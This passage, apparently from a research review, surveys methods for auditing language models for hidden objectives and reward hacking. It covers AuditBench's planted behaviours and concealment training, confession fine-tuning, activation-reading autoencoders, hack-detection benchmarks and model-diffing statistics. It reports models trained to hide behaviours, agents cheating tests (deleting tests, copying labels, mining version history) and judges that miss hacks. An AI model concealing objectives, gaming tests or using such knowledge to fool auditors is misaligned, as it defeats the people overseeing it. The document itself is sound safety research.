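Part of the difference must come from having more attempts. An agent's early outputs influence its later prompts, so an agent that forms a wrong idea early may pursue it for the rest of the investigation. A fresh investigation may make a different mistake or none. If each investigation succeeds 13% of the time and they are independent, four of them will include at least one success 43% of the time. At 10% each, it takes five to reach 41%. An aggregator that could always recognise the right answer would therefore reach about 42% with four or five investigations, even if it learned nothing from reading them together.

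Recognising the right answer is difficult, however. Talaei and colleagues ran 30 independent sessions on each model and reported the share that succeeded. They decided against counting a model as caught if any session named its bias, because an auditor who does not know the topic cannot tell which session is right. Joint analysis might also help by letting an aggregator combine partial findings that no single investigation could have turned into an answer, but the two success rates do not show how much of the improvement this explains.

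### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

The 2025 game used a single target model, so its results may depend on how that model was made. For *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, researchers trained copies of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others appear only when a particular subject comes up, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, or invented citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

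Each behaviour was planted in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked.

To train the models to hide the behaviour, the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions and another model to rewrite the replies without them. They then trained one version of each model on the rewritten replies and on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Another version also received the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). Confessions became much rarer, especially with KTO. Combining the 14 behaviours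 with two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every configuration it could set system prompts and hold conversations, and 12 of the 13 configurations added one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word-pieces), it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them captured the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, which made 896 runs per configuration. Ten guesses is generous, so the success rates are better for comparing tools than for predicting how often a real audit would succeed.

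| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-persona sampling or text completion | The agent writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies 50 transcripts and their summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A second model writes many inputs | 51.6% |
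| Scaffolded user-persona sampling | A second model writes many inputs | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A second model writes many inputs | 58.0% |

A scaffolded tool has a second model write 20 or 100 varied inputs, optionally guided by a hint from the agent, then runs the target on all of them and returns the whole set. This spares the agent from writing varied inputs one at a time. The unscaffolded versions use the same underlying techniques but did no better than ordinary chat, which the researchers attribute mainly to under-use. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When the agent could prefill answers, it often chose words that the target would probably have said anyway.

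The number of outputs may matter as much as their variety. The 25,000-token limit applied only to text the agent wrote, not to tool outputs. One call to a scaffolded tool could return 100 outputs of up to 128 tokens each, while one ordinary message returned one reply. None of the 13 configurations gave the agent 100 replies in ordinary chat, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better prompts from the effect of more samples.

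The advantage also depends heavily on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. This is probably a favourable case, because text completion resembles the format these models learned the behaviour from. On models trained on demonstrations with KTO, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a model with a real hidden objective is more like these models than the ones trained on documents, *AuditBench* gives little reason to expect any of its tools to help much.

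### Evidence that the agents failed to use

An agent can receive evidence of a hidden behaviour and still fail to identify it. Petri's summaries of the model that becomes peppier directly described its escalating enthusiasm, but agents mistook this for sycophancy. Another model had a planted behaviour of writing code that passes only the given test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. When sparse autoencoders revealed internal features about programming problems in this model, the agents asked it generic coding questions.

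Extra evidence could also keep agents from doing useful work. Agents that read Petri's summaries probed the target about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and half of them used those probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with ordinary chat. However, they recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. The researchers point to Petri's default seed instructions, which mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

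The selection of transcripts may have added to the problem. Petri produced about 318 conversations with each target, and the agent received the 50 that looked most concerning or bizarre. Ranking transcripts individually favours dramatic events and would discard a mild habit that appears in every conversation, which is the kind of evidence that joint analysis needs.

The researchers also found a behaviour that nobody had planted. They had a language model scan 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for anything unusual, which revealed that some targets went on to write the user's next message after finishing their own. A targeted classifier found this in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts, almost always with KTO models, and the researchers traced it to an error in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The scan had also flagged other oddities,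 but these recurred in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new samples, which shows that sampling the same prompt again is an easy way to distinguish recurring behaviour from one-off outputs.

### Agents that can read activations

*AuditBench* found that tools that read the model's internals were less useful than the best black-box tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. It describes training two models, both starting as copies of the target. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the texts become more informative as training proceeds.

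Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested these autoencoders (NLAs) on the model with the reward-model objective from the 2025 game. Without access to the training data, an agent with NLAs found the root cause 12–15% of the time. Without NLAs the rate was below 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and used an NLA to read the activations across the reply. The NLA's output described the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases.

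The results are compatible because the two studies set different tasks. In *AuditBench*, the agent had to name a behaviour. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it had to find the common cause of many behaviours, and a report succeeded only if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found, which is the task closer to *AuditBench*, but they helped agents connect a quirk with its cause, which samples of the model's answers often do not reveal.

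The studies also compared different tools. *AuditBench* did not include NLAs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data, not with scaffolded prompting. Activation-based tools and scaffolded prompting can both work on the same target. On one *AuditBench* model that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in one of 16 runs. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, raised this to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each raised it to 15.

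NLAs require the model's weights and are expensive to train. Their explanations also contain false statements, for instance about phrases that never appeared in the conversation. Claims that recur at several nearby positions in the text are more likely to be true than claims that appear once, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for repeated themes in the explanations, much as an auditor does with a set of outputs. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the reward models that linked them.

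NLAs can also help with choosing prompts, because they can suggest when a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never voiced it, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were within noise. These measurements do not show how strongly a model believes it is being tested, but they are a reason to prefer prompts that resemble real use.

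### Asking the model outright

Sampling behaviour takes many outputs, and a direct question takes one. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers to such questions before and after training it to admit its mistakes. In each of four tasks, the model had an ordinary job and a hidden objective from its system prompt. In one task it had to book flights only on American Airlines, however expensive, and in another to make a student reveal an email address. After 20 runs with the hidden objective and 20 without it, they asked whether the model had one. They measured success by

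$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of admissions that were true and the recall $R$ is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. The untrained model denied everything, for an average $F_1$ of 0. After training the average was 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of the runs without a hidden objective. A language model that monitored the tasks from outside detected almost nothing, but the researchers had chosen tasks that are difficult for such monitors.

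The training data consists of 770 short conversations, none of which contains an example of a hidden objective. They are built from 385 school-level questions, each used once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. An auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model, which is more than black-box access but less than access to the weights. Li and colleagues did the fine-tuning through OpenAI's public interface.

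Two features of the training data were essential. First, the model had to learn to produce the false answers itself. When the researchers supplied those answers as context and trained the model only on the admissions, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and follow-up questions recovered no details of the objective on any of them. Second, the admissions had to match what the model believed. The researchers tested this with difficult questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false, although they were false, removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true restored much of it.

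To identify the hidden objective, they repeated the interrogation ten times for each transcript and accepted a detail if it appeared in at least half of the repetitions. This simple form of joint analysis accepts a true detail that appears in 70% of independent repetitions 95% of the time, and an invented detail that appears in 20% only 3% of the time. The method recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The trained model gave the decoy in only 10–32% of interrogations, so a majority vote would usually reject it. Claude with prefilled answers gave the decoy almost every time, so the same vote would have accepted it.

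It is unclear how much of this improvement reflects honesty. The training also made GPT-4.1 less obedient to its system prompt, and compliance on conflicting instructions fell from 72% to 61%. The order to keep the objective secret came from the system prompt, so some confessions may be disobedience, though the researchers doubt this is the main cause. In another test, they left the working model unchanged and had a trained copy answer questions about the working model's transcripts. Detection was slightly worse, and the copy no longer resisted the decoys.

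Questioning and sampling can fail on different models. The trained GPT-4.1 reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, so questioning can reveal an objective that has not yet affected any output. But all of these objectives were written in the prompt. Li and colleagues did not test models that acquire an objective through training, and such a model may pursue its objective without being able to describe it. An auditor can still detect the objective from the model's behaviour if some of the auditor's prompts lead the model to act on it.

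## Reading several outputs side by side with a language-model judge

To look for a hidden objective, an auditor can have a judge model read several outputs in one prompt and compare them. The auditor can do this without knowing what to score, whereas adding up separate scores requires knowing that. The outputs may be short answers or trajectories, which are full records of multi-step tasks, with every message, tool call and result. For each output, the judge returns a verdict, a description of anything wrong, and a note on how it differs from the others. It then summarises the patterns across the whole set.

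Reading outputs together could help in two ways. First, ordinary outputs may show the judge what normal work looks like, so that it notices something it would otherwise excuse. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action by a coding agent that had been asked to repair some software. The agent had searched the project's version history, where it could find the finished repair. Claude described the search as routine and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. Second, the judge may notice small signs that recur across outputs, such as chocolate in recipe after recipe. The experiments so far mostly test whether neighbouring outputs improve the verdict on each one, and provide little evidence about recurring signs.

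### The TRACE benchmark

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave judges one trajectory at a time and then several together. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the intended task. A coding agent might delete a failing test, or write a program that only returns the expected answers to known test inputs. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories, of which 249 are benign. The other 268 contain hacks of 54 kinds, and many contain more than one kind.

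Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the synthetic trajectories, including the user messages and tool results. For the hacking trajectories, its instructions named a hack and asked for it to emerge gradually. In one, the agent meets a user's requirements by changing a timeout instead of making the code faster. In another, it copies the correct labels into a machine-learning model's predictions. For the benign trajectories, the instructions asked for honest work on related tasks, and the researchers aimed for cases that take some effort to recognise as benign. Three software engineers reviewed the trajectories and accepted about 81% of them.

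Six models then served as judges. The researchers gave them clusters of 1, 5 or 10 trajectories, with benign shares of 25%, 50% or 90%, and repeated every test with three random seeds. They limited clusters to ten trajectories because several models had context windows of only 200,000 tokens. The prompt defined reward hacking and gave four examples but did not list the 54 kinds.

The researchers used two measures. The Detection Rate concerns only whether the judge correctly says that a trajectory contains a hack. It is a macro F1, which means that they calculate the $F_1$ score (the combination of precision and recall used earlier for GPT-4.1's confessions) once for hacks and once for benign trajectories, and take the average:

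$$\text{Detection Rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{hack}} + F_1^{\text{benign}}\right).$$

The Match Rate measures how well the judge's descriptions of the hacks it detected fit the true type of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 decided whether each description fit, with instructions to be generous.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest Detection Rate, which rose from 45% on single trajectories to 63% in clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations when judging single trajectories, but missed most of the hacks. It also gained the most from comparison, improving by 34 points in clusters of ten. Most of the improvement in Match Rate came from increasing the number of trajectories from one to five, and going from five to ten added little. The size of that improvement is uncertain because Deshpande and colleagues put it at about 35% without saying whether they mean percentage points, and give GPT-5.2's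 Match Rate on single trajectories as 61% in one place and no more than 41% in another.

### What a Detection Rate of 63% means

Deshpande and colleagues at one point describe the 63% as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 detected, but it is a macro F1, which averages the $F_1$ scores for hacks and benign trajectories. On TRACE's overall mix, a judge that calls every trajectory benign catches no hacks but still has a Detection Rate of 33%, the average of 0% for hacks and 65% for benign trajectories. Tossing a coin gives about 50%, so by this measure GPT-5.2's 45% on single trajectories was worse than a coin toss. If GPT-5.2 flagged no benign trajectories as hacks, a rate of 45% would mean that it caught about 12% of the hacks, and 63% would mean about 35%. If it did flag some, it caught more.

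Deshpande and colleagues do not specify which metric Claude Opus 4.5's 34-point gain refers to. If it is the Detection Rate, Claude must have started at 29% or below, since no judge exceeded 63%. But a judge that makes no false accusations should score at least 33%, so the gain may refer to the Match Rate instead.

A more serious problem is that Deshpande and colleagues give no separate prompt for single trajectories. The prompt they give tells the judge that it is analysing multiple trajectories and should compare them to find outliers. A judge that follows these instructions literally has no grounds for calling a lone trajectory an outlier. We would expect such a judge to have perfect precision and very low recall, as Claude did, although a merely cautious judge would behave in the same way. Some of the improvement in clusters may come from giving the judge a task that matches its instructions.

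### Detectors that read one transcript at a time

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-hacking data from eleven public sources, including TRACE, and tested six off-the-shelf models as detectors on 5,021 responses from six of the sources. Each detector reads a single transcript, reasons about it, and gives the probability that it contains reward hacking. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUC of 0.962 and an accuracy of 93%. Evaluating one detector on the full set cost less than five dollars.

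Detection was harder on TRACE and MALT, the two sources with long records of tool use. MALT is a collection of agent trajectories from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The four strongest detectors with results on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two sources than on the others. Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 96% to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 96% to 82.5%. The sources also differ in the kinds of hack they contain and in how people labelled them, so length and tool use may not fully explain the gap.

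These figures imply that even if Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified every MALT trajectory correctly, it must have been right about at least 68% of the TRACE trajectories. For Qwen 3.5 Flash the minimum is 64%. On TRACE's overall mix, GPT-5.2's Detection Rate of 45% on single trajectories corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 57%, and its rate of 63% on clusters to at most about 68%. Two inexpensive models reading single transcripts therefore did better than GPT-5.2 did on single trajectories, and may well have matched its accuracy on clusters. The comparison is rough, because the clusters had different benign shares and the two prompts define reward hacking differently. Still, it suggests that the single-trajectory scores in TRACE were too low, and that clusters would add less than 18 points if the single-trajectory prompt were better. Quan and colleagues cite the TRACE result but did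 not put several transcripts into one prompt, so nobody has tested their detectors that way.

A small model can do badly on single transcripts even with their prompt. Qwen3.5-4B reached an AUC of only 0.716 on TRACE, and fine-tuning it on the other sources raised this to just 0.742.

Quan and colleagues also tested a way to shorten transcripts, which could let an auditor fit more of them into one prompt. The detector copies out the most suspicious passages, then judges only those. This lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC slightly, from 0.977 to 0.958 on a set of 800 responses, but the AUC fell to 0.879 when the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the passages. Extraction, like the selection of Petri transcripts in *AuditBench*, could also discard mild habits.

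Sometimes the transcript lacks the necessary evidence. *BenchShield* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model judged a small sample of trajectories from 26 tasks with 36.4% accuracy, well below chance. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The model was given the task, the trajectory and the outcome, but no record of whether the agent's actions had tampered with the scoring. Without that record, a judge could compare ten such trajectories side by side and still be unable to tell which were hacks.

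### The same judge with one item and then many

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether seeing other items is enough to make judges more accurate on tasks outside coding. It covered harmful social-media comments, short student answers and star ratings for reviews, with 2,000 items per task. Five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters judged each item alone and then in random batches of 25. For harm and student answers, batching changed the AUC against human labels by between −0.033 and +0.010, which is close to a null result. The items were unrelated and the judge had to give a verdict on each, as when people batch items to save money, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from asking the judge to compare items.

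Individual verdicts were much less stable than the AUC. Moving items into different random batches changed 11–22% of the decisions on harm and student answers. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels, changed far fewer. One model marked a student's answer correct when judging it alone, partly correct in two batches, and correct again in a third, each time with high confidence. Verdicts change in both directions, so average accuracy is barely affected.

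Xie and Alanwar explain why a small influence on the judge's underlying scores can change so many verdicts. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed, that the threshold is at their median, and that the batch accounts for a share $D$ of their variance. Two random batches then give an item different verdicts with probability

$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}.$$

A share of 1% changes 4.5% of the verdicts, and a share of 10% changes 14.4%. Many items lie so near the threshold that a small shift changes their verdict.

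The effect comes partly from the neighbouring texts and partly from the judge's earlier verdicts. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters were steadier, but a new batch still changed 6–15% of their decisions. Repeating the test does not remove the whole effect, because batching also shifts some verdicts consistently. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases. An auditor should therefore reshuffle the clusters several times, count how often each output stands out, and give little weight to an outlier that a judge names only once.

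*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on mathematical errors. The researchers put several solutions into one sequence and marked a proposed first error in each, so each marked solution could serve as an example for the next. They used the probabilities that a language model assigned to these marks as a joint score, and trained a detector to propose errors with a high joint score. The detector's $F_1$ score was 58.3 on the easiest of four problem sets and 39.8 on the hardest, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for the same base model judging solutions one at a time without this training. However, the trained detector also reads one solution at a time when in use, so the comparison does not show how much a judge gains from reading several solutions together.

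The joint score also had a flaw that matters for auditing. It could be very high when every solution received the same label, whether or not the label was right, and the researchers had to correct for this. A judge that has called the first few outputs in a cluster benign may similarly be inclined to call the rest benign. (Batching can do harm in other ways too: *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports lower accuracy in seven of eight settings when a judge applied several criteria at once.)

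### From reward hacks to hidden objectives

TRACE provides only indirect evidence about hidden objectives, even if the improvement from showing the judge clusters of trajectories is real. In most cases a person can find a TRACE hack by reading one trajectory carefully. The engineers rated the difficulty at 2.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 means about fifteen minutes of investigation. The neighbouring trajectories may help the judge recognise evidence that is already complete in one trajectory, but the benchmark does not test whether a judge can combine fragments that prove nothing separately. Both measures score the judge's verdicts on individual trajectories, and neither scores its summary of the cluster, which is the closest thing to a verdict on the whole set.

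The clusters also differ from what an auditor would collect. An auditor samples one target model and looks for one goal behind its outputs, whereas a TRACE cluster combines trajectories from different scenarios, often with different hacks. A judge that does well on these clusters can recognise cheating alongside honest work, which is a different task from finding a preference that appears in both a recipe and a poem.

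Deshpande and colleagues distinguish syntactic hacks, which tamper with the mechanics of a test, from semantic hacks, which satisfy the wording of a requirement but defeat its purpose. Filling code with comments so that it looks well documented, for example, is a semantic hack. Judges had Match Rates of 60–95% on syntactic hacks, such as modifying a test, but only 0–40% on semantic hacks, such as manipulating style or misusing tools. The engineers did well on both. The judges' figures are averages over clusters of all three sizes, so they don't show whether comparison helped less with semantic hacks. Hidden objectives probably resemble semantic hacks more than syntactic ones, because a model that recommends Fanta breaks no rule, and an auditor has to ask why it recommends Fanta so often.

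The judges often mistakenly excused a hack because the user in the trajectory had accepted it or because the agent had openly admitted what it was doing. Even with contrasting examples in the cluster, they tended to treat badly structured solutions as ordinary poor engineering. A judge could similarly dismiss a hidden preference as a matter of taste.

Asking several judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The three best models in TRACE gave the same verdict on 90.9% of trajectories, about as often as one model agreed with itself across three runs (90.1%).

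### When every output shares the objective

All six judges' Match Rates rose as Deshpande and colleagues increased the benign share of the cluster from 25% to 90%. In a cluster of ten trajectories that is 90% benign, the judge can compare the one hack with nine examples of proper work. At 25%, most of the trajectories are hacks and there is little proper work to compare them with.

If a hidden objective affected every output, the benign share would be zero, which is lower than any share in the experiment. Side-by-side reading would then probably lose most of its advantage, though this has not been tested. No output in the cluster would stand out, and the judge could easily mistake the objective for the model's normal style. The auditor may therefore need to add outputs from a reference model for comparison.

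The effect may not be so strong. A TRACE cluster contains many kinds of hacks, whereas a single objective may produce the same feature in every output. A judge can also detect repetition without a reference, since it has learned in training that, for example, sushi does not usually contain chocolate. This helps less when a preference is only slightly stronger than usual. The TRACE prompt also asks for outliers, which implies that hacks are rare. A prompt that asked what all the outputs had in common might do better at detecting a shared objective, but Deshpande and colleagues did not try one.

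Zhong and colleagues provide independent support for using a comparison group. Their tool does not ask a judge for verdicts. It splits trajectories into single actions, has a model summarise each action in general terms, and places the summaries on a map where similar actions are close together. If $f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions at point $p$, and there are $K$ groups, the tool calculates

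$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f_{g'}(p).$$

A person then inspects actions from the places where one group is unusually dense. If a behaviour is equally common in every group, the difference is zero and the tool doesn't point the person to it. The researchers name this as a limitation.

Comparing models in this way revealed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite missing code. The original code was still in the version history, and some agents had copied it. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. The researchers also measured the average number of actions a reviewer would inspect to reach the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

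| Order of inspection | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| By difference between groups | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| By density within one group | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| At random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The comparison group made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent cannot pass without cheating. The figure of 62 varied widely between runs. In the other two cases, the misbehaviour formed a cluster dense enough to find without a comparison group. A comparison group is therefore most useful when the behaviour is hard to spot from the target's outputs alone, as a mild preference probably would be.

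The comparison group for ImpossibleBench was the same model, GPT-5, working on ordinary tasks. This comparison works when only certain tasks lead to the misbehaviour. If the objective affects outputs on every task, more outputs from the same model will show the same effects, so the comparison group has to come from a different model.

An auditor could test whether the target differs from the reference by mixing five unlabelled answers from each, all to the same prompts, and asking a judge to sort them by model into two groups of five. A judge guessing at random would sort them correctly about once in 126 attempts, so success over several reshuffled sets would be good evidence that the models differ. They might still differ only in length or tone, so the judge would also have to describe the difference.

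## Describing the pattern that a set of outputs shares

A judge may sort the answers correctly and still misdescribe the difference between them, and a two-sample test doesn't describe the difference. Researchers usually produce a description in two steps. First, a language model reads outputs from the target and the reference model on the same prompts and proposes descriptions of how they differ, such as "adds chocolate to recipes more often". The second step checks each description on outputs that the proposer has not seen. This check will remove many of the proposer's mistakes, but it can't add descriptions that the proposer missed.

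### Proposing and verifying

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, developed an early method for describing how any two collections of text differ. GPT-3 could read very little at once, so they showed it five samples from each collection and asked how the second group differed from the first. Repeating this with other samples produced 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then read 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, and judged which text in each pair fitted each description better. The best descriptions were those for which it most often chose the text from the second collection.

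The researchers tested this on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. They counted a pair as a success if any of the system's top five descriptions was close to a human one. A small version of GPT-3 succeeded 7% of the time on its own and 31% with a verifier fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning the proposer as well raised the success rate to 61%, and a larger fine-tuned GPT-3 reached 76%.

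Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, split each collection in half. Their system proposed descriptions from one half, and human raters tested a selection of them on the other. The validity of a description $h$ is

$$V(h) = P(h \text{ fits a text from A}) - P(h \text{ fits a text from B}).$$

A language model's estimates of validity had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human estimates. But in the five examples that the researchers describe in detail, the model's estimates were 1.4 to 3 times the human ones. An auditor who uses a model as verifier should trust its ranking of patterns more than its estimates of their validity.

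They also gave the proposer a goal, which described the kind of difference to look for. In a synthetic test, the two collections differed completely in one irrelevant respect, such as language, and often only partly in the relevant one, such as topic. With a verifier, GPT-4 found the relevant difference 27% of the time when given the goal and 15% without it. An auditor who does not know the hidden objective cannot supply such a goal, and the most obvious difference between two models may have nothing to do with the objective.

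### Why a pattern needs fresh outputs

Suppose, as an invented example, that chocolate appears in 31 of 200 recipes from the target and 9 of 200 from the reference. If both models used chocolate equally often, the best estimate of their shared rate would be 40 in 400, or 10%. The difference in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.155-0.045}{\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 3.7,$$

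and chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, with probability $p \approx 0.00024$.

This would be convincing if the auditor had suspected chocolate beforehand. But if chocolate was the most striking of 500 candidate patterns, a similar pattern had 500 opportunities to arise by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies $p$ by the number of candidates, which gives about 0.12, so the auditor needs fresh outputs. The auditor tests only chocolate on this second batch, so its p-value there needs no correction.

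The second batch should be larger than the first. The auditor picked chocolate because its difference was large, so the first batch probably exaggerates that difference. If the true rates match the observed ones, another 200 recipes from each model would give a p-value below 0.05 about 96% of the time. If the true rates are 12.5% and 7%, half the observed difference, that falls to about 46%.

Bonferroni is strict when several patterns are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false patterns among those the auditor accepts. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

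$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ patterns, where $q$ is the tolerated share. With 500 candidates and $q$ at 10%, chocolate narrowly fails on its own, because 0.00024 is above 0.0002. It passes if one other candidate has a p-value of 0.0004 or less. This is useful in a search for hidden objectives, since one objective may produce several habits.

Zhong and colleagues used this procedure on 21 descriptions selected by hand from 3,296, and kept 13. They tested the 21 on fresh texts, so they had to correct for only 21 tests, not 3,296. They deliberately chose descriptions that were likely to pass, so the result is weak evidence about the descriptions they didn't select.

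Testing a hypothesis on new outputs may require new prompts as well. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses separate prompts for proposing and testing hypotheses, because answers to one prompt can be nearly identical. For each context, a model reads about 20 pairs of outputs and writes one hypothesis, which is then tested blind on the held-out pairs. The hypothesis must also be specific enough that a test could show it is false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), a baseline prompt for an automated auditor requires every hypothesis to describe both the input and the expected response.

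### From text collections to chat models

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, adapted the method to pairs of chat models. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes along which the answers differ, such as from formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each validation pair is higher on each axis. They judge every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. If $\nu_i$ is 1 when the first model is higher on pair $i$, −1 when it is lower and 0 for a tie, the separability score is the average

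$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nu_i.$$

VibeCheck discards an axis if this score is below 0.05 or if the two judges barely agree with each other.

It then returns to the pairs that the surviving axes attribute to the wrong model, and GPT-4o looks for new differences there. This could help with hidden objectives, because otherwise the most obvious differences would dominate every round. In a comparison of Llama-3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the axes from one round of proposals attributed 69% of held-out pairs correctly, and three rounds raised this to 80%. Ten ready-made axes attributed 72% correctly. Llama was funnier than the other two models and commented less on ethics.

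The proposer can miss patterns. VibeCheck found most of the differences that 200 people had noticed between human answers and ChatGPT's, but missed that ChatGPT makes up facts and sticks to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, the proposer, overlooks weaknesses typical of GPT models. An auditor should therefore avoid a proposer closely related to the target, because it might share the target's habit and fail to report it. Separate runs of VibeCheck can also find different axes, so one run that finds nothing is weak evidence that no pattern exists.

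### Counting features

A proposer that writes descriptions is limited by what it notices. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead start with tens of thousands of properties and count how often each occurs. They pass every output through a separate "reader" model, which represents each word-piece as a list of numbers $x$. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one,

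$$a = \sigma(Wx+b),$$

in which almost every entry is zero. Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and training requires that $x$ can be reconstructed from $a$. Each position in the longer list is a feature, like those that Teams 1 and 2 used in the 2025 game. A language model labels it, for example as "mentions of dogs", by comparing texts that activate it with texts that do not. Because the reader is a separate model, the auditor needs only text from the target.

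The frequency of a feature is the share of outputs in which it is active. Subtracting the reference's frequencies from the target's and sorting the differences gives a list of candidate patterns. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts and found that it clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. They also found that LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned from Vicuna to handle images, sometimes added nonsensical uses of words such as "nobody" to its answers, including at the end of a refusal. Using language models alone to propose differences took two to eight times as many tokens as this method.

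A long list of features makes correction for multiple testing more important. The autoencoder had 61,521 labelled features. If none of them truly differed between two models, about 15 would still be expected to reach the p-value of chocolate in the example above. The list is also incomplete. The autoencoder has 65,536 features in total, and the missing labels may be due to its maker, Goodfire, having removed many harmful features, which an auditor might particularly need. (*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses similar features for a different purpose, to describe the kinds of text on which one language model performs better than another.)

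### A rare pattern can matter more than a common one

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. The researchers used two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts to generate descriptions, then tested the descriptions on 500 other prompts. In the approach without features, a language model listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt, an algorithm grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group in a sentence. For each pair of answers to the test prompts, a judge then decided which answer fitted a description better, or that neither did. The judge did not know which model the description was about.

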